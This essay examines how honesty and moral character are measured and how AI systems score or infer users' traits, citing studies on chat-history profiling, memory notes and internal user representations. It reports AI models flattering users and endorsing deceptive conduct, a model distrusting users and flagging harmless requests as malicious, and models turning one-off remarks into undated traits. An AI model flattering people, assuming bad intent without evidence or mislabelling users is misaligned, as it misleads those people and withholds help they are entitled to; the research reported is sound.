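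It is harder than it seems to judge someone's character from a lie in this task. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* reports experiments in which only a roll of four would make the payoffs equal. The tenth of participants with the highest Honesty-Humility scores reported more fours than chance would predict. In one of the experiments, they also seem to have concealed nearly half of their ones and twos, the rolls that paid them least. Some of them apparently lied to make the result fairer, and some may only have wanted to avoid the worst result. A scorer would have to decide whether lying to make payoffs equal counts against a person's honesty, and readers can't see that choice in the questionnaire's single score for sincerity and fairness.

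The standard test of generosity is the dictator game. The experimenter gives a participant some money, and her score is how much she chooses to pass on to a stranger or, in some versions, a charity. Carlson and Crockett (2024), whose work Sun and Schwitzgebel cite, asked online workers why they had kept a bonus that they could have donated. For 47 per cent, the main reason was financial need, such as unemployment or medical bills, yet they had been scored as selfish. People who do share may not be especially kind either, since Zhao and colleagues found in 2017 that good manners, but not compassion, predicted fair splits. Ruth's assistant knows her finances, so it could at least correct for need.

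### Measuring the whole person

If these methods struggle with honesty and generosity, one might hope that a broader score would average out their errors. Sun and Schwitzgebel argue that it would add new ones. They set four conceptual requirements for a measure of overall moral goodness:

1. There must be general facts about how morally good a person is overall.
2. The measure must correctly identify which characteristics are good and which are bad.
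3. It must weigh these characteristics correctly against each other.
4. It must apply clearly and consistently across people, groups and times.

They grant much of the first requirement. Extreme relativism, the view that nothing is wrong for everyone, seems false to them because genocide is wrong everywhere. But milder versions are harder to dismiss. Communities may reasonably differ about how much a person should share with neighbours. Stopping to help a man she doesn't know may also be riskier for a woman than it would be for a man, so failing to help would reflect less badly on her.

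To meet the second requirement, a designer needs a source of moral standards. Individual judges disagree. Majority opinion is easy to collect on a large scale, and the AI system Delphi learned from ordinary people's judgments of 1.7 million everyday situations, but majorities once accepted slavery. Ethical theories are more systematic, but they conflict with one another. A strict utilitarian would rather see $20,000 go to the global poor than to your child's university fees, and would therefore give most loving parents a lower rating.

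Even with an agreed list of virtues, someone must still decide how much weight each one gets. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask who is more moral, Tara, who is stingy but fair, or Nicholle, who is generous but plays favourites. There may be no exact answer. Rough comparisons are still possible, such as placing Martin Luther King above Stalin, but most of an assistant's users will be closer to Tara and Nicholle, and therefore harder to rank.

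The requirement of consistency is harder to meet with two judges. If one cares only about compassion and fairness, while the other gives equal weight to purity and respect for authority, they can agree on every fact about two people and still rank them in opposite orders. A model trained on both judges' ratings would learn a compromise that neither believes in.

Sun and Schwitzgebel doubt that any measure of objective moral goodness would satisfy most theorists. They expect any feasible measure to correlate with a person's actual goodness to a small to medium degree at best. That is too low for conclusions about individuals, though noisy measures can still be useful for studying groups. Sun, a psychologist who uses moral questionnaires in her research, remains considerably more optimistic than Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who has long doubted that people know themselves well.

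Their distinction between reflective traits and formative variables also matters for narrower scores. A reflective trait is an underlying disposition that causes what we observe. If honesty is reflective, it makes Ruth both return overpayments and tell friends the truth, so people who do one should tend to do the other. A formative variable is only a summary of its parts. The usual example is socioeconomic status. A pay rise raises a person's status, but status didn't cause the pay rise. Overall goodness could be formative, in which case it would exist even if compassion, honesty and fairness were uncorrelated.

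Hartshorne and May's finding that honest acts are only weakly correlated would not undermine a formative honesty score, which simply totals what Ruth has done. But the score would be much less useful to a lender, because it would give no reason to expect the same from her in situations that nobody has recorded. High agreement between its parts would not be a sign of quality, because the parts need not agree. A developer who reports an honesty score should therefore state which kind it is, since "honest" is a misleading name for a tally.

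### Honesty alone, and the lost wallets

Honesty on its own is easier to measure than goodness, mainly because people disagree less about what it is. Kant held that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, and most utilitarians think you should, but they hardly disagree that the lie is dishonest. A designer who measures only honesty also has fewer weights to choose.

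Even so, some weighting remains, because a single virtue can cover several kinds of conduct. Christian Miller, the philosopher who proposed mixed traits, counts at least five kinds of honest conduct: telling the truth, not stealing, following fair rules, keeping reasonable promises and presenting the facts completely. A salesman who never says anything false but leaves his customers with false beliefs does well on the first kind and badly on the last.

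The same act can also mean different things in different places. In 2019 Cohn and colleagues compared civic honesty around the world by checking whether people emailed the owner of a lost wallet. Emailing is a concrete act that takes little effort and is easy to count in any country, which makes it attractive as a fixed measure. Yang and colleagues repeated the study in China in 2023 and disputed what it measured. As Sun and Schwitzgebel explain the objection, people in collectivistic cultures may think it more honest to keep the wallet safe until the owner comes back for it. The email measure gives someone who does this the same score as someone who steals the wallet.

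Sun and Schwitzgebel regard claims of Chinese dishonesty on this basis as dubious and potentially harmful. Their objection leaves open whether honesty differs between countries, but it means that counting emails can't settle the question without a second measure, such as whether the wallet and its contents are still there when the owner returns. An assistant that reads its user's email would have the same problem as the original researchers, since it could see that she sent no message but not whether she had kept the wallet safe for its owner.

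## Estimating character from digital records

A developer who wants an honesty score for Ruth could ask a few thousand volunteers to fill in a questionnaire and share records of their messages and payments, then train a model to predict the answers from those records. The model could then score Ruth and every other user from records the assistant already holds, without giving them a questionnaire.

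### From records to a score

Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning in recruiting*, built a model of this kind from the CVs and short written answers of 8,313 students who had signed up with an Australian job platform. The answers averaged 95 words and were about something the student wanted to learn. The labels, which are the values a model learns to predict, were the students' self-ratings on a 20-item Big Five questionnaire.

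The researchers then turned each text into 694 numbers, called features. Some features showed which words and phrases the student used, how much the text dealt with each of 100 topics, and how many words fell into categories such as anger. Another 300 came from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar lists.

To link features to labels, Grunenberg and colleagues fitted a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts people into smaller and smaller groups by their features, such as whether they mention teamwork, and predicts the average label of the person's final group. The forest averages its trees' predictions. With 694 features to choose from, a model can easily pick up patterns that hold only by accident in the training data, so it should be judged only on people outside that data. The predictions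 correlated at 0.25 on average with the students' self-ratings.

In 2015 Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that a model could predict people's self-ratings from their Facebook likes more accurately than their friends could. The friends may still have known better what those people were like, since the study only compared predictions of how people rated themselves. Such profiling became notorious three years later with the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

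A large language model makes hand-built features unnecessary. In the simplest version, a developer pastes in someone's posts and asks for a rating, without training the model on anyone's labels. Peters and Matz tried this on Facebook posts in 2024 and got correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 with self-reports, according to Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, describe a more elaborate system called Chiron. Its language model condenses everything on file about a person into one long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Chiron subtracts the average arrow, which mostly reflects things like the length and format of the file. It then compares the remainder with a direction that stands for a trait:

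score = a × cos θ + b

Here θ is the angle between the person's arrow and the trait's direction, and a and b adjust the result to the scale of the labels. A person scores high on a trait if their arrow points along its direction and low if it points the opposite way. Chiron has 109 such directions, including one for Honesty-Humility.

### How closely the scores match self-reports

Few of these studies cover moral traits, and the largest of those few use written job interviews. In 2020 Jayaratne and Jayatilleke paired the answers of more than 46,000 job applicants with their HEXACO self-ratings. Their model's predictions correlated with the self-ratings at an average of 0.39 across the six traits, including Honesty-Humility. A later study by the same two researchers and Dai used more than 3 million interview transcripts and reached an average of 0.37, according to Matšenas and colleagues.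 Openness to experience reached 0.45 in that study, so the average can hide a weaker result for another trait.

For recorded interviews, researchers have mostly used simpler programs. *Exploring the application of a text-to-personality technique in job interviews* (2022) tested a program that counts words associated with each HEXACO trait, using sets of 102, 72 and 155 transcripts. The program's scores had small to medium correlations with self-ratings and interviewers' ratings. The scores were more valid when the interview questions gave people a chance to show the trait. This fits Doris's point about diagnostic situations, since a question about hobbies reveals little about honesty.

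In *Examining Personality Assessment in Asynchronous Video Interviews (AVIs)*, Cronje (2025) compared a keyword-counting program with 15 trained raters, using transcripts of 161 mock video interviews. Across the six HEXACO traits, the program's scores correlated at 0.29 with the raters'. But the program and the raters worked from the same answers, so a candidate who lied convincingly could get a high honesty score from both.

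Researchers have tested newer language models mainly on the Big Five and on emotional states. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used 555 interviews with American adults about recent events in their lives. Matšenas and colleagues had a chatbot ask 33 people 20 open questions. Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on essays and online posts from five datasets.

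| Study | Records | People | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunenberg and colleagues | CVs and short answers | 8,313 | 0.25 on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | 518 with complete scores | 0.27 at most |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Guided chats | 33 | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Ye and colleagues | Essays and posts | Five datasets | 0.39 on average |

The guided chats did best, perhaps because a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. But with only 33 people, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.64.

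A score can be very reliable and still be invalid. When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same interviews, its ratings for conscientiousness were practically identical each time, with a reliability of 1.00. Yet no model's ratings correlated above 0.25 with how conscientious people said they were. This kind of reliability is easy to achieve because the model only has to give the same answer about the same transcript. A developer would still need to check whether Ruth gets similar scores from her messages in March and in June.

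With 100 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words), most of the correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, the best reached about 0.22, and the full transcripts did no better.

Ruth's record is mostly payments, which seem to reveal less about personality than writing does. In 2019 Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire matched two million bank transactions with questionnaires from 2,193 account holders. Their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the Big Five, but 0.33 with materialism, which is closely related to the "greed avoidance" part of Honesty-Humility. Phone logs predicted personality better than payments did, with Stachl and colleagues reporting a typical correlation of 0.37 in 2020 from 30 days of phone logs from 624 people.

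Chiron's average of 0.39 does not reflect how accurately it scores honesty, because the texts that Ye and colleagues used for that comparison came with self-reports of the Big Five, anger, anxiety, depression and empathy, but not of honesty. Chiron's training data for Honesty-Humility were questionnaire answers, some of them simulated, and stories that another language model had written to illustrate traits. The stories add a third source of error to the honesty score, because they contain a language model's portrayal of honest people, and real honest people may write quite differently.

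Predicting particular choices is harder still. *Decoding the Human Factor* (2026) tested how well a model could predict people's reported decisions from their Big Five profiles. One such decision was whether to disclose information at once, disclose part of it, conceal it or lie. Over the whole test, the model was right 48 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy was only 31 per cent. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate for each answer, so a model can't score well by always predicting the most common one. Random guessing would give 25 per cent on a question with four options.

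### Errors that better models can fix

Some errors come from the model. Ye and colleagues found that language models bunch people's scores together. On one set of Reddit users, the scores from three leading models of 2026 were spread only about 40 per cent as widely as the users' self-ratings, while Chiron's were spread 57 per cent as widely. Ye and colleagues attribute the bunching to training that rewards models for answers people like. If Ruth's assistant does the same, it may give nearly everyone an honesty score in the seventies or eighties. Bunching alone is fairly harmless, since a developer can stretch the scale without changing anyone's rank.

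Irrelevant details matter more, because they can change the ranking. When Ye and colleagues swapped background statements unrelated to a trait, Chiron's scores moved by 0.024 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the other models' scores moved by 0.043 to 0.085, so better training can reduce this error.

But larger models exaggerated how strongly people's characteristics go together. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and had them predict the students' answers to six others, on subjects such as empathy and loneliness. The smaller models understated the relationships between these characteristics. Models with at least 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) overstated them by 19 to 39 per cent, even after a correction for noise in the questionnaires. The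 largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading models. If it does, an assistant that finds Ruth organised and friendly may be too quick to conclude that she has other good qualities.

In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues scored chatbot interviews with 130 students and 88 working adults and found a related problem. Scores for different traits resembled each other too closely, which suggests they partly reflected something general about the interview, such as how much the person wrote. An honesty score with this fault would partly measure how well someone comes across.

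### Errors that come from the labels

Other errors come from the self-reports the model learns to predict. Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge that checking a model against self-reports is "inherently circular".

To see how much this matters, suppose that self-reported honesty correlates at 0.5 with actual honesty. (Nobody knows the real figure.) If we put everything on a standard scale, we can write a self-report S as

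S = 0.5T + 0.87E

where T is the trait and E is everything else that affects the answers, such as vanity, strict personal standards or misread questions. The two parts are uncorrelated, and the squares of their weights add up to 1. For any model score M, it follows that

corr(M, S) = 0.5 × corr(M, T) + 0.87 × corr(M, E)

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.3 between the model's score and self-reports. If the model has picked up nothing of E, its correlation with actual honesty is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, higher than the 0.5 of the questionnaire it learned from. This can happen because a model trained on thousands of people can't learn errors that leave no trace in their records. If the model has learned only self-presentation, its correlation with honesty is 0, but the study would still report 0.3. If it has picked up honesty and self-presentation in the same proportions as the questionnaire,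 its correlation with honesty is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The correlation could even be negative, if the people who most overstate their honesty also write most like honest people.

Self-presentation very probably shows in both what applicants write and how they rate themselves. An applicant who wants to seem trustworthy may write that she always puts clients first, then strongly agree with every flattering item on the questionnaire. The students in Grunenberg and colleagues' study wrote their texts and rated themselves for the same job platform, and applicants tend to inflate their answers. The model could therefore have partly learned how applicants promote themselves.

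Better models can't remove this limit. In the example, a model that reproduced the self-reports perfectly would correlate at 0.5 with honesty. A model that tracked honesty perfectly would also correlate at 0.5 with the self-reports. Any higher correlation with the self-reports would require the model to learn some of the self-presentation too, so a developer who kept improving the fit could make the score a worse measure of honesty.

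Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the labels or the records already limit current models. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, a DeepSeek model and a much smaller open model all scored between 0.320 and 0.353 against self-reports. If general ability were the main obstacle, their scores would probably differ more. Chiron, a specially trained version of the small model, reached 0.39, so there was still some room to improve the model.

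A developer can tell these possibilities apart only with a check whose errors differ from those of the labels. Grunenberg and colleagues compared their scores with students' career interests, and Sylvara and colleagues found that adding their scores to self-reported personality improved predictions of cooperative behaviour at work. But participants reported their own interests and cooperation, so self-presentation could have affected these checks too.

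The private die roll would be a better check for honesty. It can show whether a thousand people with high honesty scores report fewer wins than a thousand people with low ones, though it can't show whether Ruth lied. If the two groups report equally many wins, the model has probably learned how people present themselves, even if it predicts questionnaire scores well.

The choice of questionnaire also limits the score. Honesty-Humility covers greed and modesty as well as honesty, so a developer who wants to know whether Ruth tells the truth needs different labels.

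### From a correlation to a person

Suppose that the developer does all this and ends up with a score that correlates at 0.3 with actual honesty. If honesty and the score both follow bell curves, the chance that the score ranks two randomly chosen people correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. To see why, take the difference between the two people in honesty and their difference in score. These differences also correlate at r, and the ranking is correct when they have the same sign. We can picture them as the shadows that one randomly turned arrow casts on two lines, where the angle between the lines has a cosine of r. The shadows have opposite signs for a share arccos(r) / π of all directions, and subtracting this share from 1 gives the formula.

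| Correlation with the trait | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

At a correlation of 0.3, nearly three in ten of the people the model places in the top tenth for honesty would be less honest than average.

Serious dishonesty may be rare, in which case most of the people a test accuses could be honest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 employees would steal from their employer, and that a test catches 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. It flags 35 of the 50 who would steal and 190 of the 950 who would not. Only 35 of the 225 people flagged, or about 16 per cent, would steal.

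People the test flags are three times as likely to steal as the average employee, so an auditor with time for only a few checks might reasonably start with them. But an employer who dismissed them all would be dismissing more than five honest people for every thief.

These numbers also overstate how well the test would work. Suppose the tendency to steal follows a bell curve, the 50 thieves are the people with the strongest tendency, and the test score has a 0.3 correlation with that tendency. At the same rate of false alarms, the test would catch only about 21 of the 50 thieves, and nine in ten of the people it flagged would be innocent.

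The example also shows why a buyer can learn very little from a single accuracy figure. The test classifies 795 of the 1,000 employees correctly, so a vendor could call it 80 per cent accurate. Labelling every employee honest would be 95 per cent accurate but would identify none of the dishonest ones.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) describes Thorsten-4, a model that the New York startup millionways launched in November 2026. It assesses 50 traits from interviews, emails or calls that businesses supply. The company claims 90 per cent predictive accuracy and says it checked the model against psychological tests and people's later behaviour. To interpret that figure, a buyer would need to know which behaviour the model predicted, how common that behaviour was and how often the model raised a false alarm. For comparison, the article cites a meta-analysis of more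 than 85,000 people, in which simple word counts explained about 5 per cent of the variation in self-reported Big Five traits. That is a correlation of about 0.22.

Researchers tend to be more cautious about uses like these. Ye and colleagues say nobody should use Chiron for high-stakes automated decisions in hiring, credit, insurance or diagnosis. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that language models can be useful aids under controlled conditions but can't replace validated tests when the stakes are high.

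### Mistaking circumstances for character

Errors do more harm when they fall on the same people every time. Many of the online workers who kept their bonus in Carlson and Crockett's experiment did so because they needed the money. A model trained to predict who keeps a bonus would therefore use signs of poverty, such as overdraft fees or late rent. It would then give low generosity scores to other people with overdrafts, including some who would have given the money away.

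Adjusting for income helps, but income is only a rough guide to need. Two people who earn $40,000 have very different amounts to spare if one supports a disabled parent. Recent changes in income matter too. In the experiment reported in *Decreasing Incomes Increase Selfishness* (2021), participants decided how much of an 11-euro account to give to another person, and falling incomes made them less generous. If Ruth loses her biggest client in August and cancels her food bank payment, her generosity score will fall, though nothing in the record suggests her character has changed.

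Poverty can also affect honesty scores through the questionnaire answers used as labels. One Honesty-Humility item, reproduced in *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), reads, "I would be tempted to buy stolen property if I were financially tight." People who have been short of money can answer from experience, while others have to guess and probably guess in their own favour.

Adjusting for circumstances can also go too far. Some people are poor partly because they were fired for cheating their employers, and a model that removed all effects of income from its scores would discard some evidence about their honesty. A developer can't tell from the records alone how much of the link between poverty and a low score is unfair.

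A person's voice or appearance can bias a score even when the evidence about their conduct is the same. The article on Thorsten-4 cites a University of Washington-led study in which AI models sometimes scored identical spoken answers differently depending on the speaker's accent. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models judged people's competence and likelihood of committing crimes from their facial features. Even three-year-old children judge character from faces, but the shape of a face gives no real information about someone's traits.

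An algorithm can very consistently reproduce people's impressions of who looks trustworthy without measuring trustworthiness. In 2020, Safra and colleagues used one to rate how trustworthy faces looked in portraits from 1500 to 2000. The ratings rose over time, which they took as evidence that people had come to trust each other more. Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, disputes this conclusion on methodological grounds and compares the algorithm to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from faces. Portraits could, for instance, come to look more trustworthy because painters' styles or sitters' expressions changed.

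In *Phun With Phrenology*, Wilkins somewhat scornfully describes a University of Pennsylvania study arguing that an algorithm can predict financial, academic and job success from a face. Even if it can, that would not show that the algorithm detects character. Voters and employers respond to faces, and first impressions of faces predict election results and income, so a score that captured the same prejudices would predict salaries too. If lenders used it, people with low scores would pay more for loans and fall behind more often, which would seem to confirm the score.

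## What AI assistants infer about their users

Researchers and vendors built the models described so far to score people. An AI assistant instead makes inferences about its user while doing other tasks, such as drafting an invoice or suggesting a restaurant, and it may act on those inferences without stating them. Ruth gets an honesty score only if she asks for one, but by then her assistant already has much of the information it would use to produce it.

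### Where the picture is kept

Some of the information an AI assistant has about a user comes from the current conversation. A language model works from the whole conversation each time it replies, so if a user mentions early on that she is a bookkeeper, later answers can take that into account. When she opens a new conversation, the model starts without that text unless the product supplies it again.

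AI assistants can use memory features to make inferences about their users. ChatGPT can write short notes about a user and use them in later conversations. The user can read and delete these notes. In 2025 ChatGPT also began using a summary of past chats. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) reproduces a prompt that makes ChatGPT print this summary, under headings such as "Helpful User Insights". OpenAI has since added a background process called "dreaming", which combines material from many conversations.

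A model's internal state may also contain inferences about its user that appear in no text. As the model reads, it turns words into long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them may represent these inferences. Researchers look for the patterns with probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a user's traits, such as education, from the activations. In 2024 Chen and colleagues used probes on a Llama model to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy, and took this as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user.

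*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on that evidence. A program that only counted words and short runs of letters in the users' messages was right 91 to 98 per cent of the time. The users were role-played, and their wording alone was enough to classify them, so a probe could succeed even if the model had inferred nothing about them. The model may still have represented its users internally, but the probe's accuracy can't show that it did.

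Better evidence comes from changing a model's internals and observing how it behaves. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its activations. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, and their readings predicted how the model behaved after the researchers edited its internals. In one of the paper's examples, a model infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) also describes decoders that reveal information a model fails to report about itself. So if Ruth asks her assistant what it thinks of her, its answer may differ from the beliefs it acts on.

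### What chat histories give away

For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels on each Big Five trait. At best, the model was right 61 per cent of the time, as Desmarais reported in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026), and it did better with longer histories. Guessing among three equally common levels would be right 33 per cent of the time. But Cögendez and colleagues claim only that their models beat chance "in multiple cases".

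Accuracy also depended on the topic. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44 per cent above the baseline. (If the baseline were one in three, the models would be right 48 per cent of the time.) The study did not test honesty. The models predicted conscientiousness poorly, so chats may not be a good way to find out whether people keep their promises.

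An assistant can learn more if it asks. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), ChatGPT's estimates of users' personalities correlated with the users' self-ratings at 0.44 on average when it was told to collect information about their personality, compared with 0.25 in a condition without that instruction. Ruth's chats are mostly about invoices. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody can reliably reconstruct an ordinary user's personality from a short chat about a task.

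Models tend to guess when they have little evidence. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people, removed the messages in which users described themselves, and had a model infer each user's age, gender and country from the rest. The model often got the country right, but it treated technical content as a sign that the user was male, misclassified half of the women as men, and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. A model that inferred honesty in the same way might rely on a person's job or fluency in English.

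*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how much models make up about their users. The researchers gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, then asked for things like a birthday gift, a description of the user's apartment and a letter of recommendation. Another model checked every claim about the user against the three facts. On average, 41.6 per cent of the claims were based on a stereotype or had no basis at all.

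The tasks themselves caused some of the unsupported claims, since nobody can describe an apartment from three facts about its owner's work and hobbies. The rate of these claims ranged from 27 per cent for concrete tasks such as the gift to 59 per cent for imaginative ones such as the apartment. Judging Ruth's honesty from her bookkeeping is probably closer to describing the apartment, because most of the relevant facts are unavailable.

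### How a remark becomes a trait

The notes ChatGPT saves are more faithful than this. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 notes from 65 users and judged that 77 per cent stated or paraphrased what the user had written. About 9 per cent had weak support or none. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else. About 52 per cent of the notes recorded something psychological, most often a desire.

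ChatGPT saved almost all of these notes without being asked. The largest audit so far, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), covers 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved 7,051 notes about 766 of them. Zaman and Hoque searched the message before each note for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and found no request in 95.36 per cent of cases. Dash and colleagues found almost the same share, 96 per cent.

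Users would not necessarily have objected to 95 per cent of the notes. Someone who writes "I'm allergic to nuts" may well expect an assistant to remember it. OpenAI also told users in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, though its help page emphasized their control more.

The change in meaning is more worrying for a character score. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT turned questions about passing symptoms into lasting facts about the person. After one such question, it recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". If the cough went away in a week, the undated note would still present it as current in later conversations. Zaman and Hoque give examples but do not count how often this happened. Their data come from the older memory system, so "dreaming" may handle time better or worse.

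The same step could do more damage when the note is about someone's conduct. Suppose Ruth's June excuse really was a lie. An accurate note would be "In June, Ruth told a friend she was ill and then went out to dinner." A note written like the one about the cough would be "User lies to friends", and a slightly shorter one would be "User is dishonest". That last note leaves out the date, the number of lies, the kind of situation and any doubt about whether the dinner was a takeaway for her sister.

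Designers sometimes instruct models to infer general traits from what users say. The prompt for extracting user attributes in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) requires each one to be "a stable, general aspect of the USER, not a one-time statement". A model could comply by leaving out one-off events. But the prompt also encourages inference and calls for as many attributes as possible, which could lead the model to turn events into traits. It does at least call for a confidence score with each attribute.

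One lie is weak evidence for such a label, for the same reason that most of the employees flagged for theft were innocent. Suppose that 10 people in 100 habitually lie to their friends, and that in any month 60 per cent of these habitual liars tell a lie like Ruth's, as do 20 per cent of everyone else. Then 6 habitual liars and 18 other people tell such a lie that month, so someone who tells one has a 25 per cent chance of being a habitual liar.

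Memory can then make the error grow. The lie tripled the odds that Ruth is a habitual liar, from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25 per cent. If the assistant later reads its own note, "User is dishonest", and treats it as new evidence as strong as the lie, it triples the odds again, to 1:1, or 50 per cent, though Ruth has done nothing more.

Dash and colleagues suggest that an assistant's earlier notes about a user may influence its later ones. A small trial by Sun and colleagues also gave some sign of this. The five models that accumulated guesses fastest removed at most 5 per cent of their earlier guesses as the conversation went on. But the trial had only two invented users, and the models had instructions to preserve what they had stored.

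### Testing the picture

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, propose two checks on what a model infers about a user's state, such as their emotions: running the same model several times on the same conversation, and running different models on it. If the scores disagree, nobody should act on a single one. They applied these checks to 213 measures, using call-centre conversations and three models, and only 31 passed. Some of the others were consistent enough when averaged to be useful for studying conversations in general, but not for deciding how to treat a particular caller. Even a measure that passes both checks may be invalid, because models with the same stereotype will give similar scores.

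Zhang and colleagues test whether a model can form a coherent picture of a person from a conversation alone. The model plays that person, first filling in a personality questionnaire and then making choices in everyday scenarios. The picture is coherent if the questionnaire answers match the choices. A coherent but inaccurate picture would also pass this test, and the researchers do not claim that it measures accuracy.

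Asking an assistant how much it is guessing is only partly useful. Sun and colleagues found that a model can identify its own unsupported claims moderately well. But the models that reported the least guessing tended to guess the most, though this result is uncertain because it is based on only 12 models.

### What a model expects of people in general

How an assistant treats Ruth may also depend on what it has read about other people. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on four sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. All four sets covered the same 1,625 situations and differed only in the users' main motive. Users mostly wanted to help others in one set, to exploit others in another, to get ahead by fair means in a third, and just to finish a task in the fourth.

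The copies then played a trust game in which each started with $10 and decided how much to send to another player. The amount tripled, and the other player could return some of it. Even when a player had repaid people well in ten earlier exchanges, the copy trained on exploitative users sent only $3.70 if the player was described as an "AI-assistant user", about half the $7.30 it sent if the player was described as a person. The copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 in both cases.

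When the record showed ten exchanges with poor returns, the suspicious copy sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Its distrust was therefore specific to people rather than a general reluctance to take risks. In a second model, OLMo, some of these differences were smaller or took another form.

Past requests mattered as well. Kumar and colleagues showed the models requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, each after five earlier requests from the same invented user. The three less suspicious copies were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to infer bad intent after an exploitative history than after a helpful one, which may be a sensible use of a record. The suspicious copy inferred bad intent in 99 per cent of these requests even without a history, and whether the history was helpful or exploitative made no difference. It also inferred bad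 intent in 78 per cent of plainly harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models.

Even when stories about exploitative users made up only 1 per cent of the training text, the model endorsed the cynical view of users 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on ordinary web text. Kumar and colleagues point out that reports on how people use AI, including reports of fraud, become training text for later models. They measured trust and suspicion rather than character scores, but if the effect carries over, reports of fraud by strangers could lower Ruth's honesty score.

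### Asking a flatterer for a verdict

People sometimes ask AI assistants to judge their conduct. One of the advice queries in *Social Priors* begins "WIBTA", internet shorthand for "would I be the asshole". The writer is good at bargaining and could save her husband a couple of hundred dollars on a car repair, but doesn't feel like helping. Given the same query, and before replying, the unmodified model described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted emotional balance, while the suspicious copy described someone using the negotiation "as a tool for emotional leverage".

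In practice, assistants are more likely to judge users too kindly than too harshly. Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than the humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran experiments with more than 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

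The last finding gives developers a commercial reason to keep some flattery, and models trained on users' ratings will tend to learn it. The finding also means that an assistant's moral feedback could worsen the behaviour it comments on. If Ruth asks whether the dinner excuse was so bad and the assistant says she was protecting her own needs, she may not apologise to her friend.

Flattery is a bigger problem for measurement because it depends on who is asking, so it doesn't raise everyone's score equally. In another 2025 study, *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues gave models each person's account of the same moral conflict. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both people they were not in the wrong. Ruth's assistant might similarly reassure her about her excuse, then agree with her friend that it was hurtful.

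A harsher assistant is not necessarily more accurate. The suspicious copy in *Social Priors* was the least flattering of the models tested, but it also made negative inferences about users who had done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues, in later work that Kumar and colleagues cite, trace flattery partly to unspoken assumptions about the user, most often that she wants validation. Developers might therefore do better to correct those assumptions than to make the assistant's tone harsher.

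The leading developers' published rules partly address this. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users and to assume good intentions. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 also warns against flattery, as well as against moralising when nobody asked and assuming bad intent on little evidence. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services to classify other people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including through social scoring. That ban would cover a landlord who wanted Ruth's honesty score, but it less clearly covers Ruth asking about herself.

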